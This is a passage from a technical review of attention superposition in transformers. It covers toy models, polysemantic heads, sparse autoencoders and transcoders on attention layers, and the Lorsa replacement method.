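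These results don't show that the gates were responsible. Eight heads are enough to give each of the five trigrams its own head, and the researchers didn't thoroughly compare the new layer with an ordinary eight-head layer or with one whose gates had no penalty. The new layer may also use a different algorithm from the old one. Two heads can carry out all five trigrams by predicting and cancelling, so using one head per trigram is a possible way to do the task but not necessarily how the original model did it. The penalty discourages the cancelling algorithm because both of its heads attend to the present token when the shared token is absent.

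A commenter on *Gated Attention Blocks* pointed out three kinds of sharing that the penalty would miss:

- **Different source tokens.** In Greenspan and Wynroe's model, the two heads usually attend to different positions, so the penalty for sharing a pair of positions doesn't apply.
- **Different layers.** A model with many trigrams might run out of combinations within a layer and start to combine heads from two layers. The penalty only compares heads in the same layer.
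- **Content too wide for one head.** Suppose three tasks each have to copy twice as much information as one head can carry. Three heads could manage by working in pairs: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 1. Six heads could give each task its own pair, but two gates would still be open for every task. The penalty would be the same, so it gives the model no reason to separate the tasks.

Mathwin and colleagues had already acknowledged the first of these cases. They agreed with the list and thought variants of the penalty might handle other sharing within a layer, but not sharing across layers.

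### A test for superposition across heads

These exchanges suggest a three-part test. The first part is to count the operations the layer performs, using the simplest accurate description. If each operation can have its own head, the evidence favours cooperation. Anthropic's trigrams fail this part because they reduce to two operations. Greenspan and Wynroe's task fails it at widths of 4 and above because one head could perform the task.

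If the operations outnumber the heads, the next step is to activate several of them together. If they are in superposition, their overlap should cause errors, and the model should keep fewer features when they coincide more often during training. An exact algorithm, such as predicting and cancelling, makes no such errors. This step needs data in which the features can coincide. In the scheme that stores three trigrams in two heads, the current token selects one trigram at a time, so the overlap never causes an error. Greenspan and Wynroe did not vary how often their tokens occurred.

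The last part is to retrain the model with more heads. Features that shared heads because there were too few should separate, while content too wide for one head should still need two. If the features don't separate, that is weaker evidence, because training may not find the solution in which they do. In Chan's small experiments with feed-forward networks, features stayed mixed even when there were plenty of neurons. A separate check, from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), is to remove all the other heads and see whether sharper attention would improve the one that remains. If it would, the head's diffuse attention may serve a computation that it shares with the others.

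The January 2024 model comes closest to passing the test. It has five independently generated features and two heads, and the overlaps between their loadings produce unwanted terms in its output. But the experimenters supplied its attention patterns, so it remains unknown whether a model whose heads form their own patterns would pass.

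## What whole heads do in trained transformers

Heads that form their own attention patterns can also come to depend on one another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* reports preliminary evidence of this in a two-layer attention-only transformer. Each layer has eight 8-dimensional heads, and the residual stream has 64 dimensions.

### Eight heads and 12,800 associations

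The model receives two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image to label. The third image always belongs to the same class as one of the first two. There are 12,800 classes, and each keeps the same label throughout training.

Late in training, second-layer heads attend from the third image to whichever of the two labels is correct for it, then copy that label to the output. They do so even when the label follows the wrong image, so the model must have stored in its weights which label goes with which class, and each stored association works like a skip-trigram.

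On average over many sequences, all eight heads seem to do the same thing, and their attention to the right label levels off at only about 0.8. On a single sequence, however, two heads can attend quite differently.

The researchers enlarged one head's scores before the softmax to test whether sharper attention would help. Sharpening improved the head's performance when they removed the layer's other seven heads, but it often made the whole model worse when all eight were active. They suggest that the heads hold the associations in superposition, but call this somewhat speculative.

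The second layer may perform fewer than 12,800 operations. The researchers believe the first layer turns each label into a prototype of its class. If so, the second layer only has to compare the image with two prototypes, and all eight heads could be making the same comparison with different errors.

Simple voting could then explain the sharpening result. Suppose three heads give the right label 0.30, 0.65 and 0.60 of their attention, and the wrong label the rest. The right label wins by 1.55 to 1.45. Doubling the first head's attention scores lowers its share for the right label to 0.16, and the wrong label wins. If that head favours the right label on most sequences, sharpening its attention could still help when it works alone. The experiment shows that the heads are coupled, but not that they hold more operations than there are heads.

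If voting explains the harm from sharpening a head, that harm should occur only on sequences where the head favours the wrong label, which the researchers could check. Harm on other sequences would need a different explanation.

### Independent computations in shared heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers whose correct computation is known in advance. Their training sequences combine several independent hidden processes, called factors, and the model has to update a separate estimate of each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that, for data of this kind, the equations for optimal prediction can be adjusted to the limits of attention and then predict the attention patterns and OV circuits in detail.

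*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on such data represent each factor in its own subspace of the residual stream. Each subspace has about two dimensions and is orthogonal to the others. Some attention heads specialised in one factor, some combined to update a single factor, and some contributed to several.

The reason is that the outputs of all heads add up in the stream. If $P_k$ projects onto the subspace of factor $k$, the update to that factor at position $i$ is

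$$\sum_h \sum_j A^{(h)}_{ij}\, P_k\, W^{(h)}_{OV}\, x_j.$$

Optimal prediction fixes this total and leaves open how much each head contributes to it.

For example, suppose a token $d$ positions back should influence one factor by $0.7^d$ and another by $(-0.7)^d$, which alternates in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, but two heads can produce both updates. One head attends to tokens at even distances and the other to those at odd distances, each with weights proportional to $0.7^d$. With suitable scaling in the OV circuits, the sum of the two outputs updates the first factor, and their difference updates the second.

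Both heads then work on both factors, and neither head's attention pattern is the right one for either factor. Yet the layer has two heads for two factors, which is enough to handle them without superposition. The factors also don't interfere with each other, because the heads write to them along orthogonal directions.

The paper introduces effective subspace attention to study such cases. This measure combines the attention patterns and OV circuits of all heads into one number for each subspace and pair of positions. In the example, it would recover the $0.7^d$ and $(-0.7)^d$ that are hard to see in the individual heads.

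Orthogonal representations prevent interference between the factors, but they don't imply that each factor has its own head. A head with an unreadable attention pattern may be part of a precise computation in which no features overlap. The arrangement that emerged depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the eigenvalues of the data-generating process.

### The same head on narrow and broad data

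In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, on a broad range of text. Earlier work had studied two of these heads on narrow tasks.

One of these heads, in an early layer, helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broader data it also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret", and between the two tokens of a year, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. The researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters. This makes them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

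A behaviour that looks simple can have unexpected limits. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although the year behaviour had seemed to cover 1000 to 1999.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the other head has a single, general job. It had looked like a specialist in multiple-choice questions because it attends to the correct answer and copies its label. But none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In those examples, which included dialogues, the head copied content that the model seemed to have marked as relevant. Its queries, keys and outputs also formed one continuous cloud.

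The head's key matrix takes features that are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, such as "correct answer" and other marks of relevant content, and maps them close together. This overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the head's function. A cross term between a multiple-choice query and some other mark of relevance would be spurious if the head's function were to answer multiple-choice questions, but it is useful if the function is to find relevant content of any kind.

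A third head, in a middle layer, attends between places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that name five cities and say that all are in one country, although one is not. In 98 per cent of these sentences, the head attended most strongly from the country to the foreign city. The head's queries for countries pointed away from its keys for cities in those countries (average cosine −0.47) and were almost orthogonal to its keys for other cities.

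This behaviour was much harder to recognise on ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written Zambian features to the position of that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Some attention that looks spurious from the tokens alone may therefore be a real match between features.

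None of these cases establishes superposition. A neuron in a feed-forward layer writes along a single direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. But a head can write along as many directions as it has dimensions, so it can do several unrelated jobs and keep their outputs distinct without help from other heads. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether their polysemantic head keeps its outputs distinct in this way.

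Broader surveys of heads have given mixed results on how specialised they are. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that heads in a vision transformer were barely more specialised than random groups of dimensions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the components that matter for different tasks in language models. The components shared by two tasks were mostly feed-forward blocks, while heads appeared mainly among the components specific to one task. But a feed-forward block is a whole layer and a head is only part of one, so one would expect tasks to share blocks more often anyway.

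### A search for superposition in factual recall

*Summing Up the Facts* began as a search for attention superposition, and factual recall seemed a good place to look. A model probably stores more kinds of facts than it has heads, so it might use a different combination of heads for each kind. The paper describes a scheme in which two heads handle three tasks, much like the one that stores three trigrams in two heads.

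Such a scheme needs information about the question to reach the last position, where it can determine which heads become active. The researchers found that too little of this information reached that position in Pythia-2.8b. Instead, several mechanisms each promoted a list of possible answers. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attended to "Colosseum" and promoted facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attended to "country" and promoted many countries. Some heads did both, and the feed-forward layers promoted countries too. "Italy" scored highest because it was on both kinds of list, as with the pairs in Greenspan and Wynroe's toy model.

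The output of the heads that looked up the subject often did not depend on the question. One still promoted "basketball" when the question was about Michael Jordan's country. The work is split between heads with different outputs, without a context-dependent code.

The same study also shows that a head's jobs are easy to miscount. One head promoted both sports and countries. On 10,000 more varied prompts, most of the words it promoted concerned location, and the researchers note that "basketball" can begin the name of a place, such as a basketball stadium. Other heads were harder to reduce to a single theme, including one whose top words included "beer", "tennis", "guns" and "stock".

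### Other reasons for several heads to do one job

Language models often have several heads for what looks like one job, which *Summing Up the Facts* mentions as another hint of superposition. Induction is the best-known case. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts 25 heads with the typical induction pattern in Pythia-1.4b. Some of these heads may do different jobs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, early induction heads often match exact tokens, while later ones match more loosely. One attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words rhyme.

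If the heads do the same job, they may be redundant. *HydraHead* (2026) summarises results from two groups of researchers who found that they could remove most heads from trained models with little loss of quality. But exact copies can't explain the sharpening experiment, because if one head improves when its attention becomes sharper, sharpening one of eight identical heads should not make the model worse.

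Averaging explains that result better. If eight heads read the same feature with independent errors, averaging their outputs reduces the error by a factor of about 2.8. Overlap inside the heads could produce such errors, because each head projects the residual stream into a different small space. Several heads might then do the same job because features interfere within each head, even without superposition across heads.

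A useful head can look unnecessary when it is removed, because other parts of the model can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer can cause another to make up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads. They compared a head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token with the change in that logit after they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text:

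$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed this repair effect across several families of models. The repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from normalisation alone, which needs no backup head. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation scales up everything that remains.

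Heads in one layer run in parallel, so they can't respond to each other's removal during the same pass. Compensation by later layers can hide what a head does, but it doesn't explain why several heads of one layer normally work together. To tell the explanations apart, researchers can remove a head twice, once normally and once with all later components frozen at their original outputs:

| Explanation | Effect of removing one head | Further evidence |
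|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Little loss, even with later components frozen | Removing all the copies causes a large loss |
| Averaging | Slightly more errors on the same job | The heads' errors are independent, and adding heads reduces the total error |
| Compensation | Little loss, but more with later components frozen | Later components change their outputs |
| Attention superposition | Damage to several unrelated jobs | Jobs that share heads disturb each other when they occur together |

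Damage to several jobs after a head is removed does not by itself show superposition, because removing a polysemantic head would also cause such damage. Superposition also requires more jobs than heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes this distinction for a small model in which several heads of one layer attend to recent tokens. Removing a single learned component of the query weights, which spans several heads, greatly reduced that attention. The paper describes the behaviour as distributed across heads and does not call it superposition.

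Results from retraining with more heads also need careful interpretation. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), some heads became more specialised as the total number of heads grew from two to eight. New heads may therefore perform separate functions even if the old ones held nothing in superposition.

Assigning a job to a head is uncertain. Researchers often do so when removing the head harms a behaviour, restoring it repairs the behaviour, and a linear readout of its output reveals the relevant information. Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don’t Transfer*, tested heads that passed all three checks in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that copying their activations into a different prompt often failed to transfer the computation.

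Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention features are spread over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. A convincing example would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. It might also be hidden in the weak activity of many heads that each seem to do something else when strongly active. The heads that together determine where to break a line don't qualify, because each is interpretable on its own. Jermyn and colleagues earlier reported significant evidence of attention superposition, but it came from learned features that did worse when each was restricted to one head.

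## Sparse dictionaries for what attention layers write

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the output of all the heads in a layer at once to find operations spread over several heads. Such an SAE can learn features that belong to one head or draw on several, without anyone deciding which in advance.

### One dictionary for all heads

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the method. At each position $i$, they take the weighted average of values that each of the $H$ heads has computed and join these averages into one long vector:

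$$r_i = \big[\,r_i^{(1)},\, r_i^{(2)},\, \dots,\, r_i^{(H)}\,\big].$$

In GPT-2 Small this vector has 768 entries, 64 from each of 12 heads. The SAE rebuilds it from a few active features out of a dictionary of 24,576, or 49,152 in two of the layers. The vector is taken before the output matrix $W_O$ because multiplying by $W_O$ sums the heads' outputs, which makes them hard to tell apart.

Each dictionary feature $a$ has a direction $d_a$ that also consists of $H$ slices, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature, so Kissane and colleagues define the head's share as

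$$\frac{\lVert d_a^{(h)} \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert d_a^{(k)} \rVert}.$$

This share is the same for every text. To see what activated a feature in a particular text, they use direct feature attribution. Apart from a bias, the feature's activation before the ReLU is the dot product of $r_i$ with an encoder vector $w_a$. Cutting both vectors into slices and writing out the averages gives

$$w_a^\top r_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^{(h)}_{ij}\; w_a^{(h)\top} v_j^{(h)}.$$

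Each term is the contribution that head $h$ makes by attending to position $j$. Summing the terms over positions gives the contribution of a head, and summing them over heads gives the contribution of a source position.

An alternative is to describe each head's output separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) does this to find the heads involved in known tasks. A feature in a dictionary built this way cannot span several heads.

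### What the dictionaries contain

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on three models:

| Model | Layers | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L, a two-layer model | Second | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small | All twelve | 3–21 | 76–99% | 60–97% |
| Gemma-2B | Layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

Loss recovered compares the effect of replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction to the effect of deleting that output. If deletion raises the loss by 0.10 and the reconstruction raises it by 0.02, the SAE recovers 80 per cent. For the last column, members of the team judged 30 random features per layer by hand. With so few features, the uncertainty is large. For the GPT-2 Small layer at 60 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 41 to 77 per cent.

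Three families of features appeared in every model. Induction features predict a token because it followed the current token earlier in the text. Local context features stay active for a short stretch, such as a question, while high-level context features track a subject, such as pets, through most of a text. GPT-2 Small also had features for continuing a sequence of numbers or dates, for predicting a name from the context, and for suppressing a token that had already appeared.

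One induction feature in the two-layer model predicts "board". A single head accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the feature's activation. Strong activations almost always matched this description, but many weak ones did not. Kissane and colleagues expect superposition to cause some of these mismatches. They also suggest that their automatic check missed looser cases of induction, and that the dictionary was too small to give every real feature its own entry.

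The same head had a share of at least 0.6 in 586 features, and 450 of them passed an automatic test for induction on a particular token. In a comparison group of 500 features with little connection to the head, three passed. The dictionary thus divides induction into hundreds of features according to the token copied.

SAE features can also reveal information that studies of whole heads missed. Earlier researchers knew that when GPT-2 Small has to name the recipient of a gift, some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they didn't know what the signal was. Three SAE features suggested that it records whether the name first came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this without the SAE, by replacing the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. Prompts with different names and extra filler text, but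 the same order around "and", preserved 93 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, while changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 per cent. But the SAE reconstructions in layer 0 and the later layers distorted the model's behaviour on this task, so the team couldn't trace the whole computation through features.

### The survey of GPT-2 Small

To survey all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues listed the ten features in which each head had the largest share. An annotator then judged whether the ten had a common theme:

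| Top ten features | Heads | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

The estimate that at least 90 per cent of the heads do several unrelated jobs counts every head outside the first row. Counting the heads in the second row as single-purpose would lower it to 85 per cent.

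About a fifth of the randomly sampled features in GPT-2 Small were uninterpretable, which could have made some single-purpose heads look mixed. But if every head had one job and uninterpretable features were the only source of exceptions, roughly two thirds of the heads would have had at most two exceptions among their ten features, and only 15 per cent did.

A more serious weakness is that the annotator has to judge which features are unrelated. All ten features of head 10 in layer 5 track the subject of a text, but the annotator classed the head as mixed because the subjects differed. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that it could be a general context head. Luger and colleagues' multiple-choice head shows how apparently separate specialities can be one job under a broader description. Conversely, a head whose top ten features are related may have other jobs that those features don't show.

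The team confirmed without using the SAE that one head in layer 10 has two jobs. They removed each head in the layer in turn on two sets of artificial prompts, one that required copying a digit from earlier in the text and another that required completing a web link. Removing this head raised the loss most on both sets. The team did not test the other heads this way, so 90 per cent is a rough estimate of how many heads lack an obvious single theme. It does not measure superposition across heads, because the survey deliberately chose features that depend mainly on one head.

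The survey helped explain why layer 5 has two induction heads. One head's features mostly involved matches of two or more tokens, while a single matching token was enough for the other. In tests on repeated random tokens, the first head's average attention to the expected position rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once two tokens matched. The second head's attention was already 0.7 with one matching token. When Kissane and colleagues shortened longer matches in ordinary text to a single token, attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in the first head but stayed at 0.43 in the second. Heads that seem redundant can therefore attend under different conditions.

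Similar surveys are now possible in much larger models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs for the joined head outputs in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and the release also includes SAEs for the chat models.

### A feature that several heads compute

The second layer of the two-layer model has a feature that activates inside questions starting with "Which" and raises the probability of a question mark. Unlike the "board" feature, it depends on several heads, three of which each accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in its activation. The word "Which" accounted for more than half the variance, and for over 95 per cent when the feature was strongly active. Kissane and colleagues suggest that SAEs could therefore help researchers study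 attention superposition.

The feature is weak evidence of superposition. Three heads may all attend back to "Which" and write similar information, which redundancy or averaging would explain equally well.

An SAE can also create a shared feature out of separate ones. Suppose two heads respond independently to the same word, so they are always active together, and they write orthogonal vectors of length 1. A dictionary with one feature per head needs two active entries to describe this, with a total activation of 2. A single feature covering both heads needs one entry, with an activation of 1.41, and reconstructs the output equally well. Training for sparsity will favour the shared feature even though each head works alone. Establishing whether the feature is a real unit of the model requires other evidence, such as a test of whether later layers use the combined output differently from its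 parts.

### Two layers in one dictionary

The same issue affects evidence that attention features span layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the heads' value vectors, before attention mixes them, in the two layers with the clearest induction heads (4 and 10) of an 18-layer model. They trained one SAE on both layers together and one on each layer separately. At the same reconstruction error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. At the same total L0, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower.

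Jermyn and colleagues regard this as significant evidence of attention representations that span layers, though they present all these results as preliminary. A simpler explanation is that the residual stream carries many features unchanged from layer 4 to layer 10. The value matrices of both layers would then read the same features, which the separate SAEs must encode twice and the joint SAE only once. If the two layers had exactly the same features, the joint SAE would need half the combined L0 of the separate SAEs. If repeating the comparison on the residual stream at these two layers gave a similar reduction in L0, that would suggest the result mainly reflects features persisting in the stream.

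The size of the saving is also uncertain. To compare the SAEs, Jermyn and colleagues added the errors of the two separate SAEs and divided by $\sqrt{2}$, but did not explain why. Two SAEs with an error of 0.3 each therefore get a combined error of 0.42. If the joint SAE's error is an ordinary average over both layers, the comparison favours the joint SAE.

They also used the two-layer SAE to look for distinct types of attention feature. An operation that copies many kinds of information, such as induction, should appear as a large cluster of features with the same head shares, while a skip-trigram should appear as a small one. Instead, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no separate groups. This makes it hard to tell where one operation ends and another begins, or to count operations by counting dictionary features.

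### Low-dimensional outputs and dead features

Many features in these dictionaries never activate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, connect these dead features to the shape of the data. They studied the attention output after $W_O$, as the layer adds it to the residual stream, and measured its effective rank. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of a large sample of outputs, then

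$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

The effective rank equals the number of dimensions if the outputs vary equally in all directions, and is lower if they vary mostly in a few. It was around 60 per cent of that maximum for attention outputs, compared with about 90 per cent for feed-forward outputs and residual streams. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1-8B, the attention output had an effective rank of 2,523 out of 4,096. Keeping 39 per cent of the directions there was enough to recover 99 per cent of the loss caused by deleting the output, while feed-forward outputs needed 95 per cent of the directions. The residual stream did not always have a higher effective rank than the attention output. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the stream had an effective rank of 990 and the attention output 1,122.

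The output matrix $W_O$ causes much of the reduction by shrinking some directions of the joined head outputs. In Llama, 32 heads of width 128 could fill all 4,096 dimensions if each wrote to its own subspace. Wang and colleagues suggest that superposition across heads makes these subspaces overlap, but heads that write redundant information would have the same effect. Either way, the reduction has little effect on interference, because two random directions typically overlap by about 0.020 in 2,523 dimensions, compared with 0.016 in 4,096.

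The effect on SAE training is larger. Wang and colleagues used SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero. A feature that starts in a random direction may lie mostly along directions in which the outputs hardly vary. Its activation then tends to be too small to be among the top $k$, so it receives no gradient to improve it. The table gives the percentage of features that were dead, meaning inactive over 10 million tokens, in dictionaries of 32,768 features for Llama 3.1-8B.

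| Layer and activation | Effective rank | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 25.6% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 39.0% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs had more dead features in every comparison, but effective rank can't be the only cause. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32, nearly half the features were dead at one layer and almost none at the other. Wang and colleagues don't identify the causal mechanism.

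To remedy this, they start every feature inside the subspace where the outputs vary most. They find the main singular vectors of the outputs, usually the first 768, project the random starting directions onto them and use the same directions for the encoder. With 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, this reduced the number of dead features from 16,144 to 4. An existing method, which adds a loss term to push dead features back into use, left 55 dead.

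With a million features, the new starting directions alone left more dead features than the extra loss term did. Wang and colleagues therefore added an optimiser that updates a feature only when it is active. Together the two changes reduced dead features from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent. The starting directions helped little when training began with a high L0 and lowered it gradually, probably because the features drifted out of the subspace early.

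In the smaller dictionary, reviving features doubled the number of live features but reduced the normalised reconstruction error only from 0.334 to 0.317. The features were also no easier to interpret. In a blind rating, 31 of 50 features from the new SAE and 30 of 50 from the ordinary one showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. The number of live features depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE, so finding far more dictionary features than heads is not enough to show that a layer has more attention features than heads.

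### The missing half of attention

A dictionary of attention outputs describes what the heads wrote, but not why they attended where they did. Direct feature attribution takes the attention weights $A^{(h)}_{ij}$ as given. On a multiple-choice question, it can show that a head copied the label "B" from the second answer. As Jermyn and colleagues point out, the model's reasoning lies in the choice of that answer, which the output features don't explain. Output features also show only the position that receives information, so a researcher has to find the source separately for each text. Value dictionaries leave out attention altogether.

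Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer multitoken transcoders, which jointly learn what information to move and a mixture of heads to move it. These still use the original model's attention patterns, while Lorsa, a sparse replacement for the whole attention layer, computes its own. Researchers can't determine from an output dictionary or direct feature attribution whether a real match or a cross term made a head attend to a position. For that, they have to split the attention score itself into contributions from pairs of features.

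## Replacing attention layers with many sparse units

Researchers can replace an attention layer instead of describing its output. They build a substitute layer from many simple units and train it to produce the same output from the same input. If each unit has one clear function, the units are candidates for the original layer's attention features. Gated attention blocks did this for toy models, and other methods apply the idea to language models.

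### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

Jermyn and colleagues first tried an ordinary attention layer with many more heads than the original. It had to match the original layer's output, and each new head would count as one attention feature. A wide layer could do this by simply copying the original heads, so the researchers added a penalty on complicated ones:

$$\sum_h \Big[\, \lVert W_{QK}^{(h)} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV}^{(h)} \rVert_* \Big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1.$$

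The nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Among matrices of the same overall size, those of rank 1 have the smallest nuclear norm.

The exponent $\beta$ has to lie between one half and one. To see the lower bound, suppose the original layer implements $N$ independent skip-trigrams, each with rank-one QK and OV matrices of norm 1. Separate heads have a total penalty of $N$, while a single head has a penalty of $(N \times N)^\beta = N^{2\beta}$, so separate heads have the lower penalty if $\beta$ exceeds one half.

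Induction, by contrast, should stay in one head. Its QK circuit matches $N$ possible tokens, and its OV circuit copies $M$ kinds of information whichever token matched. One head costs $(NM)^\beta$, while $N$ heads that each match one token cost $N M^\beta$, which is more if $\beta$ is below one. With $\beta = 0.75$, the penalties are:

| Operation | In one head | Divided among heads |
|---|---|---|
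| Four independent skip-trigrams | 8 | 4 (four heads) |
| Induction with $N = M = 10$ | 32 | 56 (ten heads) |

Nuclear norms take a lot of computation, but penalizing the squared entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ gives the same minima as penalizing the nuclear norm of their product.

The trained layers contained heads for particular skip-trigrams and heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think poor optimisation is the most likely reason. They had trouble running large numbers of heads efficiently and had no clear measure for comparing the many possible loss functions and settings. They still think the approach could work, though not easily, but they have moved on to simpler experiments.

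### Multitoken transcoders

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. Ordinary transcoders replace feed-forward layers and handle one position at a time. Jermyn and colleagues' multitoken transcoder also moves information between positions. Leaving out the output bias, it computes

$$z_{ja} = \sigma(w_a^\top x_j + b_a), \qquad \tilde A^{(a)}_{ij} = m_{0a} I_{ij} + \sum_h m_{ha} A^{(h)}_{ij}, \qquad \hat y_i = \sum_a d_a \sum_{j \le i} \tilde A^{(a)}_{ij}\, z_{ja}.$$

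The encoder finds the strength $z_{ja}$ of feature $a$ at each source position $j$. The feature then moves along its own attention pattern $\tilde A^{(a)}$, a sum of the original heads' patterns weighted by learned head loadings $m_{ha}$. The decoder writes the feature along a single direction $d_a$ at the destination. The term $I_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so a feature can also stay at its own position.

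The researchers trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s, or the first break in a repetitive code pattern. Another responded to negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and its output changed sign at the negation. Induction features relied mainly on the known induction heads, and several often had almost identical loadings.

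Some features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. A single head can't do this, because attention weights are never negative, but a mixture of heads can. The researchers don't know what these features do, but suggest that they may detect changes from one token to the next.

The transcoders also provided evidence that an attention feature combines where information comes from with what it contains. Jermyn and colleagues trained an encoder purely as an SAE, so that it learned nothing about movement between positions, and then moved each of its features through one head. The results were much harder to interpret than those from a single-head transcoder that learned both parts together, and the fit was comparable or worse except at very low L0.

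Jermyn and colleagues clustered the features by their head loadings and found that the cluster sizes followed the same kind of smooth power law as in the two-layer value dictionary. They take this to mean that operations range continuously from narrow to broad. However, cluster size counts dictionary features, and a large dictionary may split one direction into several features.

### Tying each feature to one head

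To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second kind of transcoder in which each feature could use only its largest head loading. At equal error, these single-head transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features (L0). Their features also looked worse because they attended much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, partly because the unrestricted transcoders mix patterns in the same way as their 2024 toy model.

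Some gap was inevitable because the unrestricted transcoder can reproduce any single-head transcoder. The size of the gap is more informative, but a large gap can also occur without superposition.

In the earlier example, two heads attend to even and odd distances and together update two independent factors. An unrestricted transcoder needs one feature for each factor. One feature's pattern is the sum of the two heads' patterns, and the other's is their difference. A single-head transcoder needs a separate feature for each combination of factor and head, so its L0 is four instead of two, even though nothing is in superposition.

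Averaging could have a similar effect. Suppose three heads copy the same information along the same direction but assign 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of their attention to the right position. One unrestricted feature can reproduce their sum, but doing so with single-head features takes three. If the three attention patterns were identical, one single-head feature with a longer decoder vector would be enough. The test therefore rules out exact copies as the source of the gap, but not heads that copy the same information with different errors.

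Polysemantic heads could explain why the single-head features looked worse. A multitoken transcoder has no gate at the destination, so a feature tied to one head follows that head's attention pattern even when the head is performing a different function. An unrestricted feature can include a second head with a negative loading to cancel the unwanted attention.

Interference inside the original heads also carries over to the transcoder. If a spurious score makes a head attend to the wrong position, the pattern $A^{(h)}$ that the transcoder receives already contains that error. A mixture may cancel the error, but it can't show which features caused it.

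### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) computes its own attention patterns. Zhengfu He, Junxuan Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* and trained it on every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1-8B.

Each Lorsa unit $u$ reads one number from the source position and writes along one direction at the destination. Its value weights form a single vector $w_u$, and its output direction is $o_u$:

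$$z_{iu} = \sum_{j \le i} A^{(g)}_{ij}\, w_u^\top x_j, \qquad \hat y_i = \sum_{u \,\in\, \mathrm{Top}K(i)} z_{iu}\, o_u.$$

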